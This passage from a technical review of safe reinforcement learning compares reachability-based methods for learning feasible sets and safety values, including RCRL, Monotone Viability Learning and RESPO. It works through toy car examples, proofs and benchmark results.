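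A large M can also push a learned border the other way, because networks tend to smooth over jumps. If the value rises in a straight line from −1 at a feasible state to 25 at a nearby infeasible one, it crosses zero after only 1/26 of the distance. Nearly all the states between them are then classified as infeasible, including any that are feasible.

### What the two mistakes cost

If the learner mistakes an infeasible state for a feasible one, the policy pursues reward when it should be limiting the damage. At (2, 3), the toy car's true values are +1 for braking, +4 for coasting and +8 for accelerating. An estimate that is 1 too low everywhere does no harm, because braking is still the only action that looks safe. If the estimates are 4 too low, coasting also looks safe and earns more reward, so the car coasts and ends at least 4 meters past the wall instead of 1. In a related test, Zheng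 and colleagues left infeasible states out of policy training, so the policy never learned to recover. Costs rose in all six tasks, in one from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit.

The opposite mistake, treating a feasible state as infeasible, reduces the return. Suppose the learner's estimates are 4 too high at (6, 3) and at the states that follow. The car ignores reward, brakes at every step, stops 3 meters short of the wall and stays there. Its return is 2.99, about half of the 5.96 it could have earned safely. The car doesn't crash, though, and minimizing V_h from a feasible state is safe. For most applications, this is the better of the two mistakes.

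The recursion makes the worse error, mistaking an infeasible state for a feasible one, more likely because the minimum over actions selects the lowest estimate. Suppose an infeasible state has ten actions, each with a true value of +1, and the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −2 and +2. Each action has a one-in-four chance of looking safe, so the chance that at least one does is 94%. The state then looks feasible, and the next update passes the error on to the states that lead to it. The method with M = 25 counters this by training two networks for Q_h and using the larger of their estimates. The problem is worse for offline learners because the minimum may select an action that is absent from the data, so they restrict the minimum with expectile regression.

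### Values that are never negative

A learned cost value is almost never exactly zero, so using V_c to separate feasible from infeasible states requires a small tolerance. In a toy navigation task, Zheng and colleagues counted a state as feasible if its cost value was at most 0.001. If a violation costs 1 per step and γ is 0.99, a state from which the violation never ends has a cost value of 100, so the network has to be accurate to one part in 100,000 of its range. An upward error of 0.01 would cause a feasible state to be classified as infeasible. In the experiment, the learned cost value excluded much of the feasible set, which made the policy overcautious.

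With a looser threshold, the learner classifies some infeasible states as feasible. For example, at a threshold of 0.1, it misses a single violation of cost 1 that is more than 229 steps away. The threshold is also one more number to choose.

Safety values that don't sum costs can have the same weakness. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues define h as never negative, so a safety value built on that h is exactly zero at every feasible state.

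### Discounting without changing the sign

If the standard discount moves the border because it mixes the present h into the value, one can try discounting in a way that leaves signs alone. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, do this for systems in continuous time. For a safety task in discrete steps, their update amounts to

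max{ h(s), γ·min over actions of V(s') }

Here γ multiplies only the future value. The solution is the largest γᵗ·h(s_t) on the trajectory, under the policy that minimizes it. Since γᵗ is positive, the value is positive exactly when some h on the trajectory is. The update is still a contraction, by the same argument as before. With M = 25, γ = 0.99 and a violation 400 steps away, the standard discounted value is about −0.53, which has the wrong sign, while this value is about +0.45.

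If a trajectory stays safe forever, every γᵗ·h(s_t) is zero or negative, but the terms shrink toward zero as t grows, so their upper limit is exactly zero. Over an infinite horizon, every feasible state therefore has the value 0, and the value is never negative. The border is exact in theory, but a network has to distinguish zero from slightly more than zero, much as with a cost value. In the experiments of El-Hajj and colleagues, h lies between −1 and 1 and the discount rate is 1 per second, so a collision ten seconds away contributes less than 0.00005.

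The method still works on small problems. In one of their tests, a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, had to stay out of a forbidden disk. The learned border closely matched a numerical reference. Their algorithm needs a model of the dynamics because it simulates every candidate control at every sampled state. They also leave open whether the updates still converge when a neural network does the fitting, because the contraction proof covers only exact updates and regression after each update can undo the contraction.

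### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give up the numerical value and learn the feasible set directly. They start with K_0, the set of all states that satisfy the constraint now, and shrink it step by step:

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

Pre(K) contains the states from which at least one action is certain to lead into K. K_1 therefore contains the states that can stay safe for one more step, and K_k contains those that can stay safe for k more steps. The toy car's state (2, 3) is in K_0 because the car has not reached the wall. It is also in K_1 because braking leads to (0, 2), which still satisfies the constraint. But every action at (0, 2) takes the car past the wall, so (0, 2) is not in K_1 and (2, 3) is not in K_2. The state (3, 3) is in K_k for every k.

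This is the undiscounted recursion started from h, a kind of start that keeps it from getting stuck too high. It converges without a discount because the sets only ever shrink. Wang and Zhang prove that the states left in every K_k are exactly the largest feasible set, under three assumptions: K_0 is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action. The assumption about actions rules out a state that can stay safe for any finite number of steps but needs a different first action for each number, with no first action that works forever. Unlike a contraction proof, the theorem does not bound how many rounds are needed.

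To learn the sets from recorded data, they train a new network in each round. The target for a transition is 1 if the transition involved no violation and its next state belongs to the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. A state 90 steps from an unavoidable violation eventually gets a target of 0, just like a state two steps away, so the margin does not shrink with distance as it does under discounting.

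The network estimates the probability that the behavior policy's next action leads safely into the previous set. A state stays in the set if this probability is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. A wrongly removed state can never return, and its removal makes the states that lead to it more likely to be removed too. Wang and Zhang therefore keep any recorded state from which the recorded trajectory went k steps without a violation, even if the network's estimate is below p_min.

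A second theorem covers this learned version for deterministic systems. Let C be a set of safe states in which the behavior policy always has a probability of at least α of staying in C without a violation. Suppose that, at every state not yet rejected, the network overestimates the probability by at most ε₊ and underestimates it by at most ε₋. If ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋, the learned set contains all of C and, in the limit, no infeasible state. With p_min = 0.1, the network must never overestimate by 0.1 or more at any of these states in any round, which cannot be confirmed from a finite dataset. The condition on α can also fail. If the recorded drivers brake only 5% of the time at (3, 3), where braking is the only safe action, the network should reject that state even if its estimate is perfect, unless the dataset contains a safe trajectory from it.

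#### The check against a reference solution

Wang and Zhang compared their method with two others on a Dubins car that must avoid a disk of radius 0.8. They computed a reference solution on a grid and classified 60,000 test states. In the table, overlap is the number of states that are feasible under both the method and the reference, divided by the number that are feasible under at least one. The figures are averages over three training runs.

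| Method | Overlap | Infeasible states called feasible | Feasible states called infeasible | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| Zheng and colleagues | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Monotone Viability Learning has slightly more overlap than El-Hajj and colleagues' method, even though the latter uses known dynamics. Zheng and colleagues' method has the least overlap but made none of the dangerous mistakes, so someone who cares only about safety might prefer its border.

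Wang and Zhang link this caution to the discounted value, whose zero level does not mark the exact border. This does not seem to fit the direction of the error, because discounting lowers values and so makes more states look feasible. More likely causes are the expectile fit, which settles somewhat above the true minimum over actions, and the smoothing from a large M, if they used one.

The task is also too short to test the method on the discount bias it is meant to address. The overlap passed 99% by the eighth round and leveled off around the tenth, so nearly all infeasible states here collide within about ten steps. At γ = 0.99, discount bias begins only at much longer horizons.

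#### The 17 benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang then trained policies from fixed datasets on eight simulated robot tasks and nine driving tasks, with a limit of 10 on the cost per episode. Their method stayed within the limit on all 17. Of the six methods they compared it with, only GSCO, which controls how far the policy strays from the data, also did so. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, Monotone Viability Learning had an average cost of 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks, compared with 0.17 and 0.38 for Zheng and colleagues' method. It also earned more reward than theirs on 16 of the 17 tasks.

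These results are good, but they are weaker evidence about the learned sets than the Dubins car results, because the methods differ in many other ways. Wang and Zhang train their policy to imitate the highest-reward fifth of the recorded trajectories whose total cost is at most 10, rather than training it on the two-part objective. A second pair of networks then checks each proposed action, and if the action fails, the program picks the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. On the robot tasks, imitation alone got the most reward, with an average cost close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced the cost but also much of the reward. The full method had the lowest cost of the three, so the check contributes something that the other two parts do not.

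Removing the rule that protects recorded safe trajectories raised cost and lowered reward. The best p_min varied by task. On a task where a drone flies in circles, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 cut both cost and reward, but at 0.3 the cost rose again. On the three tasks where Wang and Zhang tried it, training the sets on a quarter of the data worked about as well as using all of it.

They also stopped the recursion after at most 100 rounds. A state from which the violation can be delayed for 150 steps but not avoided belongs to K_100, so even a perfect learner would still classify it as feasible. The discounted value with M = 25 and γ = 0.99 would in theory classify that state correctly, though a network would add its own errors. In these experiments, then, yes-or-no targets give a clearer margin within the horizon but do not extend the horizon.

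## Training online with a multiplier for each state

An online learner starts without knowing the feasible set, and the data that would reveal it comes from the learner's own trial and error. Yu and colleagues therefore train the policy and the safety value at the same time. Their algorithm, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), works on the penalized problem introduced earlier:

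min over π, max over λ, of E[ −V_r^π(s) + λ(s)·V_h^π(s) ], with 0 ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ_max

The split between feasible and infeasible states appears during training, because λ(s) settles at a finite value in feasible states and climbs to the cap λ_max in infeasible ones. The formula has no explicit term for feasibility.

### How the multipliers separate the states

Training updates each λ(s) the way the Lagrangian method updates its single λ, but with V_h^π(s) in place of the excess cost. The multiplier rises if the current policy violates the constraint after starting from s. It falls, but never below zero, if the policy stays safe by some margin.

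At an infeasible state, λ(s) can only rise. At (2, 3), the toy car's violation is at least 1, so with a step size of 0.1, each update adds at least 0.1 to λ, which reaches a cap of 100 within 1,000 updates. If a state is only just infeasible and the policy's violation there is 0.01, λ takes 100,000 updates to reach the cap. Until then, reward has more influence at that state than it should.

At a feasible state, λ rises while the policy crashes, and the growing penalty pushes the policy toward safer actions. Once V_h^π is below zero, λ falls, reaching zero if the highest-reward policy is safe. If safety requires giving up reward, λ should settle at a positive value, with V_h^π exactly zero. For the toy car at (6, 3), the undiscounted penalized score is 6 + (1 − λ)·V_h^π, by the same reasoning as at (2, 3). The best safe plan stops at the wall, where V_h^π = 0, and the matching multiplier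 is 1.

Multipliers that depend on the state come from *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which used them a year earlier with a limit on the cost value of each state. A table cannot hold a multiplier for every state of a continuous system, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). The paper also uses this network to classify states. A multiplier of zero means the state is inside the feasible set, a finite positive value means it is on the border, and an infinite value means it is infeasible. In the obstacle tasks, the paper treated any output above 2 as infinite, and this threshold depended on the scale of the value functions. In one test episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks were in a simulated robot's way. The robot turned and waited. The multiplier fell as the blocks moved away and was zero on the final stretch to the goal.

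A finite positive multiplier marks a state where satisfying the constraint lowers the reward. Such a state can be some way from the border of the feasible set, so the middle category is not quite right. The toy car's state (6, 3) has a positive multiplier, but it is well inside the largest feasible set, with V_h* = −3.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* had far fewer episodes with unsafe actions in more than 10% of steps, the allowed limit, than three methods with a single expected-cost constraint. In a task where a robot must reach buttons among obstacles, 3 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 52 to 73 for the other methods. In a driving task, 8 exceeded it, compared with 47 to 77. Its returns were also the lowest in both tasks. It may have exceeded the limit less often partly because it was more cautious overall, since its average rate of unsafe actions was about 6%, while the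 other methods averaged between 10% and 17%. A single multiplier with a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap in episodes over the limit.

RCRL replaces the cost value with V_h. A cost value is never negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier λ could rise but never fall, even after the policy had become safe. V_h is negative when the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, so λ can fall even with a limit of zero.

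### What the cap does

Yu and colleagues' proof that the penalized problem approaches the two-part problem starts by separating the feasible starting states from the infeasible ones. (This is the step that treats the policy's choices in the two groups as independent.)

For a feasible start state s and a fixed policy π, the maximization over λ sets λ(s) to zero if V_h^π(s) is negative, so the penalty vanishes. If V_h^π(s) is positive, the maximization makes λ(s) as large as possible, and the penalty is infinite unless λ(s) is capped. The best policy must therefore satisfy the constraint. Policies that satisfy it incur no penalty, so the best of them is the one with the highest reward value.

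At the infeasible starts, λ(s) equals λ_max under every policy, so the policy minimizes −V_r^π(s) + λ_max·V_h^π(s). Dividing by λ_max doesn't change which policy is best, and gives

V_h^π(s) − V_r^π(s)/λ_max

Since the reward value is bounded, the second term shrinks to nothing as λ_max grows, and only the worst violation is left to minimize.

With a finite cap, some weight on reward remains. Suppose a robot in an infeasible state can choose between two actions:

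| Action | Return | Worst violation | Score at λ_max = 100 | Score at λ_max = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | −80 | −980 |
| B | 10 | 0.95 | −85 | −940 |

In the penalized problem, the score is the return minus λ_max times the violation. A scores higher at a cap of 100, and B scores higher at a cap of 1,000. The scores are equal at a cap of 200, where the penalty for A's extra 0.05 of violation equals its extra 10 units of return. The two-part objective does not include the return here, so it ranks B higher.

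If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns differ by at most 100. Any cap above 2,000 is then enough to rank policies correctly when their violations differ by at least 0.05. Guaranteeing this for differences of 0.001 requires a cap above 100,000.

A cap that is too low can also leave the hard constraint unenforced in feasible states. With λ_max = 0.5, the toy car's score from (6, 3) is 6 + 0.5·V_h^π, which increases the farther the car drives through the wall. The policy update multiplies the safety term by λ(s), so with a very high cap, such as λ_max = 1,000, a few infeasible states can outweigh hundreds of feasible ones in the network they share.

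Yu and colleagues don't list a value for λ_max among their experimental settings. Their multiplier network ends in a softplus function, which keeps the output positive but does not limit it from above.

### Three learning speeds

RCRL trains four networks: a reward critic Q_r, a safety critic Q_h, the policy and the multiplier. (A critic estimates the value of an action.) Each round has four steps:

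1. The policy acts, and the learner records the reward, h and the next state s'.
2. The reward critic moves toward r + γ·Q_r(s', π(s')), and the safety critic toward the discounted safety target described earlier, with the current policy's action in place of the safest one.
3. The policy changes so as to lower −Q_r(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·Q_h(s, π(s)).
4. The multiplier network changes so as to raise the same quantity.

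The current policy's feasible set can be small early in training, so V_h^π can be positive in many feasible states. To deal with this, the critics learn fastest, so that their estimates keep up with the policy, and the multiplier learns slowest. Suppose a car's early policy brakes with only half force and crashes from 30 meters. If the multiplier learned quickly, it would reach its cap there before the policy had learned to brake properly, and the policy would treat a feasible state as infeasible. Ganai and colleagues explain in their survey that a slow multiplier captures the overall trend of feasibility, including whether some policy during training kept the state safe.

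Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how learning speed affects a related method. The method adds a network that estimates the probability of a violation. This network should learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Speeding it up and slowing it down both reduced the reward. When it learned too fast, it converged to the current policy's probability of a violation instead of the safest policy's. When it learned too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large in the meantime.

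Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RCRL converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. The conditions are:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and rewards and violations are bounded.
- Some policy that the network can represent satisfies the constraint from every feasible start.
- The networks are smooth, in the sense that their outputs and slopes do not change abruptly.
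- Each learning rate shrinks over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The policy's rate must also become negligible next to the critics', and the multiplier's next to the policy's.

Learning rates of k^−0.6 for the critics, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier at update k would meet the last condition. After a million updates, the policy's steps would be about 16 times smaller than the critics', and the multiplier's about 16 times smaller than the policy's. These ratios keep growing, so the proof can treat the slower networks as fixed while the faster ones converge. It first shows that the critics converge for a fixed policy, then that the policy converges for a fixed multiplier, and finally that the multiplier converges.

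The convergence proof uses a finite λ_max to bound the size of the updates, but the equivalence proof requires λ_max to go to infinity. For any finite λ_max, the two proofs therefore support convergence to a local optimum of the penalized problem, which only approximates the two-part problem.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Their tasks have continuous states and actions, the smoothness of neural networks is an open question, and a finite training run cannot have learning rates with an infinite sum. They also train a randomized policy to help exploration and remove the randomness only for testing. They aim to keep the three learning rates in the right order throughout, but their settings only partly do so. In the drone experiment, the critics' rate starts at five times the policy's and both end at the same value,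 so the gap closes when the theorem requires it to widen. The policy also updates only every fourth step and the multiplier every twelfth, which helps preserve the order. In the Safety Gym experiments, the critics and the policy have the same learning rate throughout.

### The experiments

The simplest test was the double integrator, where the learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution. The point mass must keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5 and can accelerate by at most 0.5 in either direction, so at speed v it needs a distance of v² to stop. At speed 2, for example, it must start braking at least 4 units before the limit. Yu and colleagues also computed feasible sets with two planners. The first planner's set was close to the numerical solution, apart from errors due to its grid. The second planner used a control barrier function, and its set was too small.

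A barrier function is a standard tool for keeping a system safe, and it served as a baseline in the other experiments too. It limits how fast h may rise toward zero by requiring

ḣ(s) + μ·h(s) ≤ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and the user picks μ. For a car at distance d from a wall, h = −d and ḣ = v, so the rule is v ≤ μ·d. With μ = 0.1 per second, a car 30 meters away may drive at only 3 meters per second, although the braking car of the earlier examples could stop from more than 24. The rule is safe for this car, but it rules out many feasible states.

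#### The quadrotor

In the second experiment, a simulated drone with two rotors had to follow a circle in a vertical plane while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The circle has radius 1 and its center is at height 1, so two thirds of it lies outside the permitted band. The best safe policy therefore follows the circle where it can and stays near the edge of the band elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues built RCRL and four baselines on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a store of past transitions. The first baseline was a Lagrangian method with an expected-cost constraint, and the second subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. The third used a barrier function, and the fourth used a safety index, a hand-designed formula that combines the distance to the limit with the speed of approach. The results are averages over five training runs.

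| Method | Violations | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| RCRL | none by the end of training | close to the best possible within the band |
| Barrier function | none | poor: the drone only flew level |
| Safety index | flew above the upper limit | poor: mostly level flight |
| Lagrangian | frequent | higher return than RCRL |
| Fixed penalty | frequent | higher return than RCRL |

The higher returns in the last two rows come from following the circle outside the band. Among the methods without violations, RCRL was clearly the best at tracking, but its margin over the barrier function depends partly on the choice of μ. With μ = 0.1, the barrier function allows a drone at the middle of the band to approach a limit at only 0.05 units per second. A higher μ would allow a faster approach.

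The feasible sets that RCRL learned also made physical sense. RCRL classified a drone near the edge of the band as infeasible if it was moving outward and as feasible if it was hovering. The barrier method, by contrast, classified the entire band as unsafe at a vertical speed of 1.

The results show that RCRL gets good reward safely from feasible states, but they don't show how well it limits violations from infeasible ones, which is the second half of the objective. In training, the drone's starting height was between 0.25 and 1.75, so about a third of the starts already violated the constraint, and in others the drone was moving too fast to stay in the band. But every evaluation began with the drone at rest in one of four positions inside the band, all of which are feasible because the drone can hover.

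#### Safety Gym

The third set of experiments used Safety Gym, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. A point robot, a car and a four-legged robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards or pillars detected with simulated laser range readings. This time Yu and colleagues built the methods on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from recent trajectories. In each state, they used the h of the nearest obstacle to represent all the obstacles.

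RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to the baselines' or better. Violations under the barrier and safety-index methods fluctuated near zero but did not settle there. The exact feasible set is unknown in these tasks because of the sensors, so low violation rates are only indirect evidence that RCRL learned it.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues got less favorable results when they ran RCRL as a baseline for their own method, in tasks with random elements. RCRL tended toward extremes, with high reward and high cost in a task with a rolling ball and low reward and low cost in a driving task. In a button-pressing task with moving obstacles, it earned slightly more reward than their method but had over three times as many violations. RCRL's theory covers only deterministic systems, so these tasks were outside its intended range, and the comparison came from a competitor.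 There is also a possible handicap. Ganai and colleagues define h as never negative, and if they gave RCRL the same h, its multipliers could rise but never fall. (Their main objection concerns the objective itself, which doesn't guarantee a return to safety.)

### Violations and instability during training

Yu and colleagues state two limits of RCRL. It aims for a safe policy at the end of training and does not prevent violations during training. It also explores the border of the feasible set instead of staying well inside, because the highest reward often lies on the border, and this leads to more violations early on. The best plan for the toy car passes through (3, 3), where any action except braking leads to a crash, so even a small error in Q_h can cause one. Such crashes are a more serious problem on a physical robot than in a simulator.

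A later criticism concerns training itself. Zheng and colleagues, whose co-authors include two of RCRL's authors, write that RCRL suffers from "severe training instability" because its parts train together. An error in a critic changes the policy, the new policy changes the data and the values that the critics must learn, and the multiplier responds to all of it. (Their own method avoids much of this by learning the feasible set from recorded data before it trains the policy.)

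The toy car shows that even perfect critics would not remove the problem. From (6, 3) its score is 6 + (1 − λ)·V_h^π. If λ is 0.9, the best policy drives through the wall as far as the episode allows, so V_h^π is large and λ rises. If λ is 1.1, the best policy brakes at once and stops 3 meters short of the wall, so V_h^π is −3 and λ falls. If λ is exactly 1, every policy has the same score. No value of λ makes stopping at the wall the only best policy, so the car alternates between driving through the wall and stopping well short of it.

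In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a multiplier network makes such swings worse. An update that raises λ at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby, because one network computes λ for both. When a new policy stops visiting a dangerous state, training on other states can lower λ there even though it should stay high.

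They propose two changes. The first is a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, weighted by ρ/2, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. The second replaces the usual small update to the network's weights with a target, max{λ(s) + ρ·F(s), 0}, where F is the safety measure, and fits the network to it. With V_h as the measure and ρ = 1, the toy car settles quickly. Starting from λ = 0, the best plan goes 1 meter past the wall, because going farther adds more penalty than reward. The target for λ is then 0 + 1 = 1. With λ = 1, the linear terms cancel and only the squared penalty remains, so the car stops exactly at the wall and λ stays at 1.

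Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each. A method based on *Feasible Actor-Critic*, with a multiplier network and ordinary updates, fluctuated strongly during training, and at high speeds its multipliers marked almost the whole arena as dangerous. Their method was steadier and achieved the best overall balance of return and cost. When they kept the squared penalty but returned to ordinary multiplier updates, the fluctuations increased again, so the fitted target accounts for part of the improvement.

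This is good evidence that multiplier networks can be unstable, but it isn't a direct test of RCRL. All the multiplier networks in the comparison used a cost value instead of V_h, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a cost value of up to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. Their convergence proof also assumes that the reward is concave in the policy and the safety measure is convex in it, which is rarely true for robots. The proof also requires a finite optimal multiplier. No such multiplier exists at an infeasible start, because raising λ always increases the penalty, so the proof doesn't cover the states that the second objective was designed for.

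## Choosing what to minimize when a violation is unavoidable

In infeasible states, RCRL minimizes the worst violation, V_h. The main alternative is to minimize the cost value V_c, the discounted sum of the violation sizes at each state. Trajectories can rank differently under the two objectives. The table uses γ = 0.99 and assumes no violations after the ones listed.

| Violations, step by step | V_h | V_c |
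|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 8.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 1, ten times in a row | 1 | 9.56 |

The first two trajectories have the same V_h, so minimizing V_h does not favor the first, even though the second violates the constraint for three more steps. Of the last two, minimizing V_h selects the trajectory with ten violations of 1, while minimizing V_c selects the one with a single violation of 5.

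Which option has the lower V_c depends on the discount factor and on how cost grows with the size of the violation. The ten small violations have the lower V_c when γ is below about 0.83. They also have the lower V_c when the cost is the square of the violation, because the single violation then has a cost of 25 and the ten small ones still total 9.56. Higher powers bring the ranking closer to that of V_h. Discounting also makes V_c lower when a violation is delayed, while delay doesn't lower V_h. A violation of 5 that happens 100 steps from now adds only 1.83 to V_c.

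V_h suits harm that depends on the peak violation, such as a load that snaps a cable, while V_c suits harm that builds up, such as a radiation dose or time spent in the oncoming lane.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH, their safety filter, on a case that seems to call for V_h. A simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints is pushed near a region representing the space a person occupies, and h is the deepest penetration of any part of the robot into that region. Falling over does not count as a violation, so after a hard push the robot can give up its balance and fall away from the person. FAITH kept the robot out of the region in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier-function filter and 21.5% for a walking policy without a filter. In the episodes where every method failed, the average peak penetration was 0.153 with FAITH, 0.165 to 0.175 with the barrier filters and 0.253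 without a filter. The difference between the filters is small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation of 0.184 for FAITH.

V_h doesn't always distinguish a robot that brushes against a person from one that comes to rest on top of them, because both can have the same peak penetration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation excludes the severity of impacts and injuries.

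### RESPO's objections and objective

Ganai and colleagues (2023) make three objections to RCRL and replace V_h with V_c in their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO).

The first objection to V_h is that it gives a weak learning signal. Suppose an update changes a trajectory's violations from 1, 1, 1, 3 to 0, 0, 0, 3. V_h stays at 3 in all four states, whereas the undiscounted V_c at the start falls from 6 to 3. The objection applies only to states up to the peak. If the violations change from 3, 2, 2, 2 to 3, 0, 0, 0, V_h is unchanged in the first state but drops from 2 to 0 in the second, and a method that trains on every visited state can learn from that drop.

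The second objection is that minimizing V_h does not ensure a return to the feasible set, as in the earlier example of the robot in a hazardous patch. The third is that RCRL's theory covers only deterministic environments and policies.

For deterministic environments, RESPO's objective is

maximize over π: E[ V_r^π(s) · (1 − φ*(s)) − V_c^π(s) · φ*(s) ]

subject to: V_c^π(s) = 0 at every feasible starting state s

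Here φ*(s) is 0 if s is feasible and 1 if it is infeasible. This is Yu and colleagues' formula with V_c in place of V_h in both parts. The replacement makes no difference in the constraint in theory, because a cost limit of zero amounts to a hard constraint, but it changes which policy is best in infeasible states.

### When V_c guarantees a return

Suppose a robot is in a hazardous patch where h = 1, and the only way out takes ten steps through a worse area where h = 5. The table compares staying with leaving, counting from the next step.

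| | V_h | V_c, γ = 0.99 | V_c, γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 1 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Leave | 5 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

The robot should stay where it is under V_h for any discount factor γ, but under V_c it should leave if γ is above about 0.978. With a lower γ, violations in the distant future are discounted too heavily to outweigh ten bad steps now.

Ganai and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic environments with an infinite horizon. If some policy can reach its own feasible set from s in a finite number of steps, then RESPO's optimal policy also reaches its feasible set in finite time, with the lowest possible V_c, for a range of discount factors close to 1.

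The proof compares two bounds. Let n be the number of steps needed to get in, and let h_max be the largest possible violation. Getting in then costs at most

h_max · (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

A trajectory that never gets in must keep violating the constraint. If each of its violations is at least h_min and they are never more than w steps apart, it costs at least

h_min · γʷ / (1 − γʷ)

As γ approaches 1, the second bound grows without limit while the first never exceeds n · h_max, so getting in eventually gives the smaller discounted sum of violations. For γ near 1, the proof requires 1 − γ to be below roughly h_min / (n · w · h_max). In the patch example, n is 10, w is 1 and h_max is five times h_min, so γ must be above about 0.98, which is close to the exact threshold. If the violations came ten steps apart, γ would have to be above about 0.998. Ganai and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments.

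The proof also needs h_min to be above zero and w to be finite. Both hold if the number of states is finite and the policy always takes the same action in the same state, but the first can fail for a robot in continuous space. Suppose the robot creeps toward the border of the feasible set and its violation halves at every step: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It never enters the set, but its total cost stays below 2. If the alternative is to enter at once through a single violation of 3, minimizing V_c selects creeping at every discount. The same example contradicts the informal explanation in Ganai and colleagues' survey that a trajectory which stays outside has an infinite undiscounted cost. Assigning a cost of 1 to every violating step would restore the guarantee here, but V_c would then no longer reflect how severe each violation is.

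### When feasibility is a probability

Since hardly any state is certain to stay safe in a random environment, Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a probability, which they call the reachability estimation function:

φ^π(s) = E[ max over t ≥ 0 of 1(h(s_t) > 0) ], starting from s_0 = s

On each trajectory the maximum is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a violation under π. φ*(s) is this probability under the safest policy. RESPO uses the same objective as before, but φ*(s) can now be any number from 0 to 1. In a state with φ* = 0.2, the objective puts a weight of 0.8 on reward and 0.2 on reducing violations.

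This probability depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose a car's brakes fail on average once in 10,000 steps and every failure causes a violation. The probability of a violation is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps, and it approaches 100% as the horizon grows. With an infinite horizon, φ* would be 1 everywhere and the objective would no longer include reward. Ganai and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this extreme by assuming a finite maximum horizon.

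The 2023 paper defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest V_c, whereas the survey defines φ* as the lowest achievable probability of a violation. The two definitions agree in deterministic environments but can differ in random ones. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of a violation of 100, and another is certain to cause a violation of 1. The second is safer under the paper's definition because its expected cost is 1 rather than 10, so φ* is 1, whereas the first is safer under the survey's definition, so φ* is 0.1.

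The constraint is harder to interpret in stochastic environments. Ganai and colleagues require V_c^π(s) = 0 "with probability 1 − φ*(s)", but V_c is already an average over trajectories, so it is a fixed number for each state and policy. They presumably mean that a trajectory should have no violations with that probability. If φ* is the lowest achievable probability of a violation, only policies that achieve it satisfy the constraint, and reward is used only to choose among them. The algorithm is less strict because it replaces the constraint with a weighted sum.

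#### Checking the recursion

To learn the probability from single steps, Ganai and colleagues use the recursion

φ^π(s) = max{ 1(h(s) > 0), E[ φ^π(s') ] }

The recursion for φ puts the expectation inside the maximum, which is correct only because φ uses an indicator of whether a violation occurs and ignores its size. If the present state violates the constraint, the indicator is 1, and the result is 1 whether the expectation is taken inside or outside the maximum. If it does not, the indicator is 0, and both orders give the expected future value. The order would matter if the recursion used the size of the violation. Suppose the present violation is 1, and the worst violation still to come is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The worst violation on the whole trajectory is then 1 or 3, with an average of 2, but the maximum of the present violation and the average future one is only 1.5.

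The learned version, p(s), has a discount so that repeated updates converge. It trains toward

max{ 1(h(s) > 0), γ·p(s') }

This changes what p(s) means. For essentially the same recursion, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* that the solution is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the first violation. Trajectories without a violation contribute zero. With γ = 0.99, p(s) = 0.37 can mean a 37% chance of an immediate violation or a certain violation about 100 steps from now. The value also doesn't depend on how severe the violation is or whether others follow.

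The discount also helps by keeping p(s) at about 0.01 for the car whose brakes fail once in 10,000 steps, even with an infinite horizon, so reward still counts.

#### How p(s) blends the two goals

RESPO trains its policy on a Lagrangian with a single multiplier λ for all states:

min over π, max over λ, of E[ (−V_r^π(s) + λ·V_c^π(s)) · (1 − p(s)) + V_c^π(s) · p(s) ]

The weight on reward is 1 − p(s), and the weight on cost is λ(1 − p(s)) + p(s). The table shows these weights for a state where a violation is certain, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 2.

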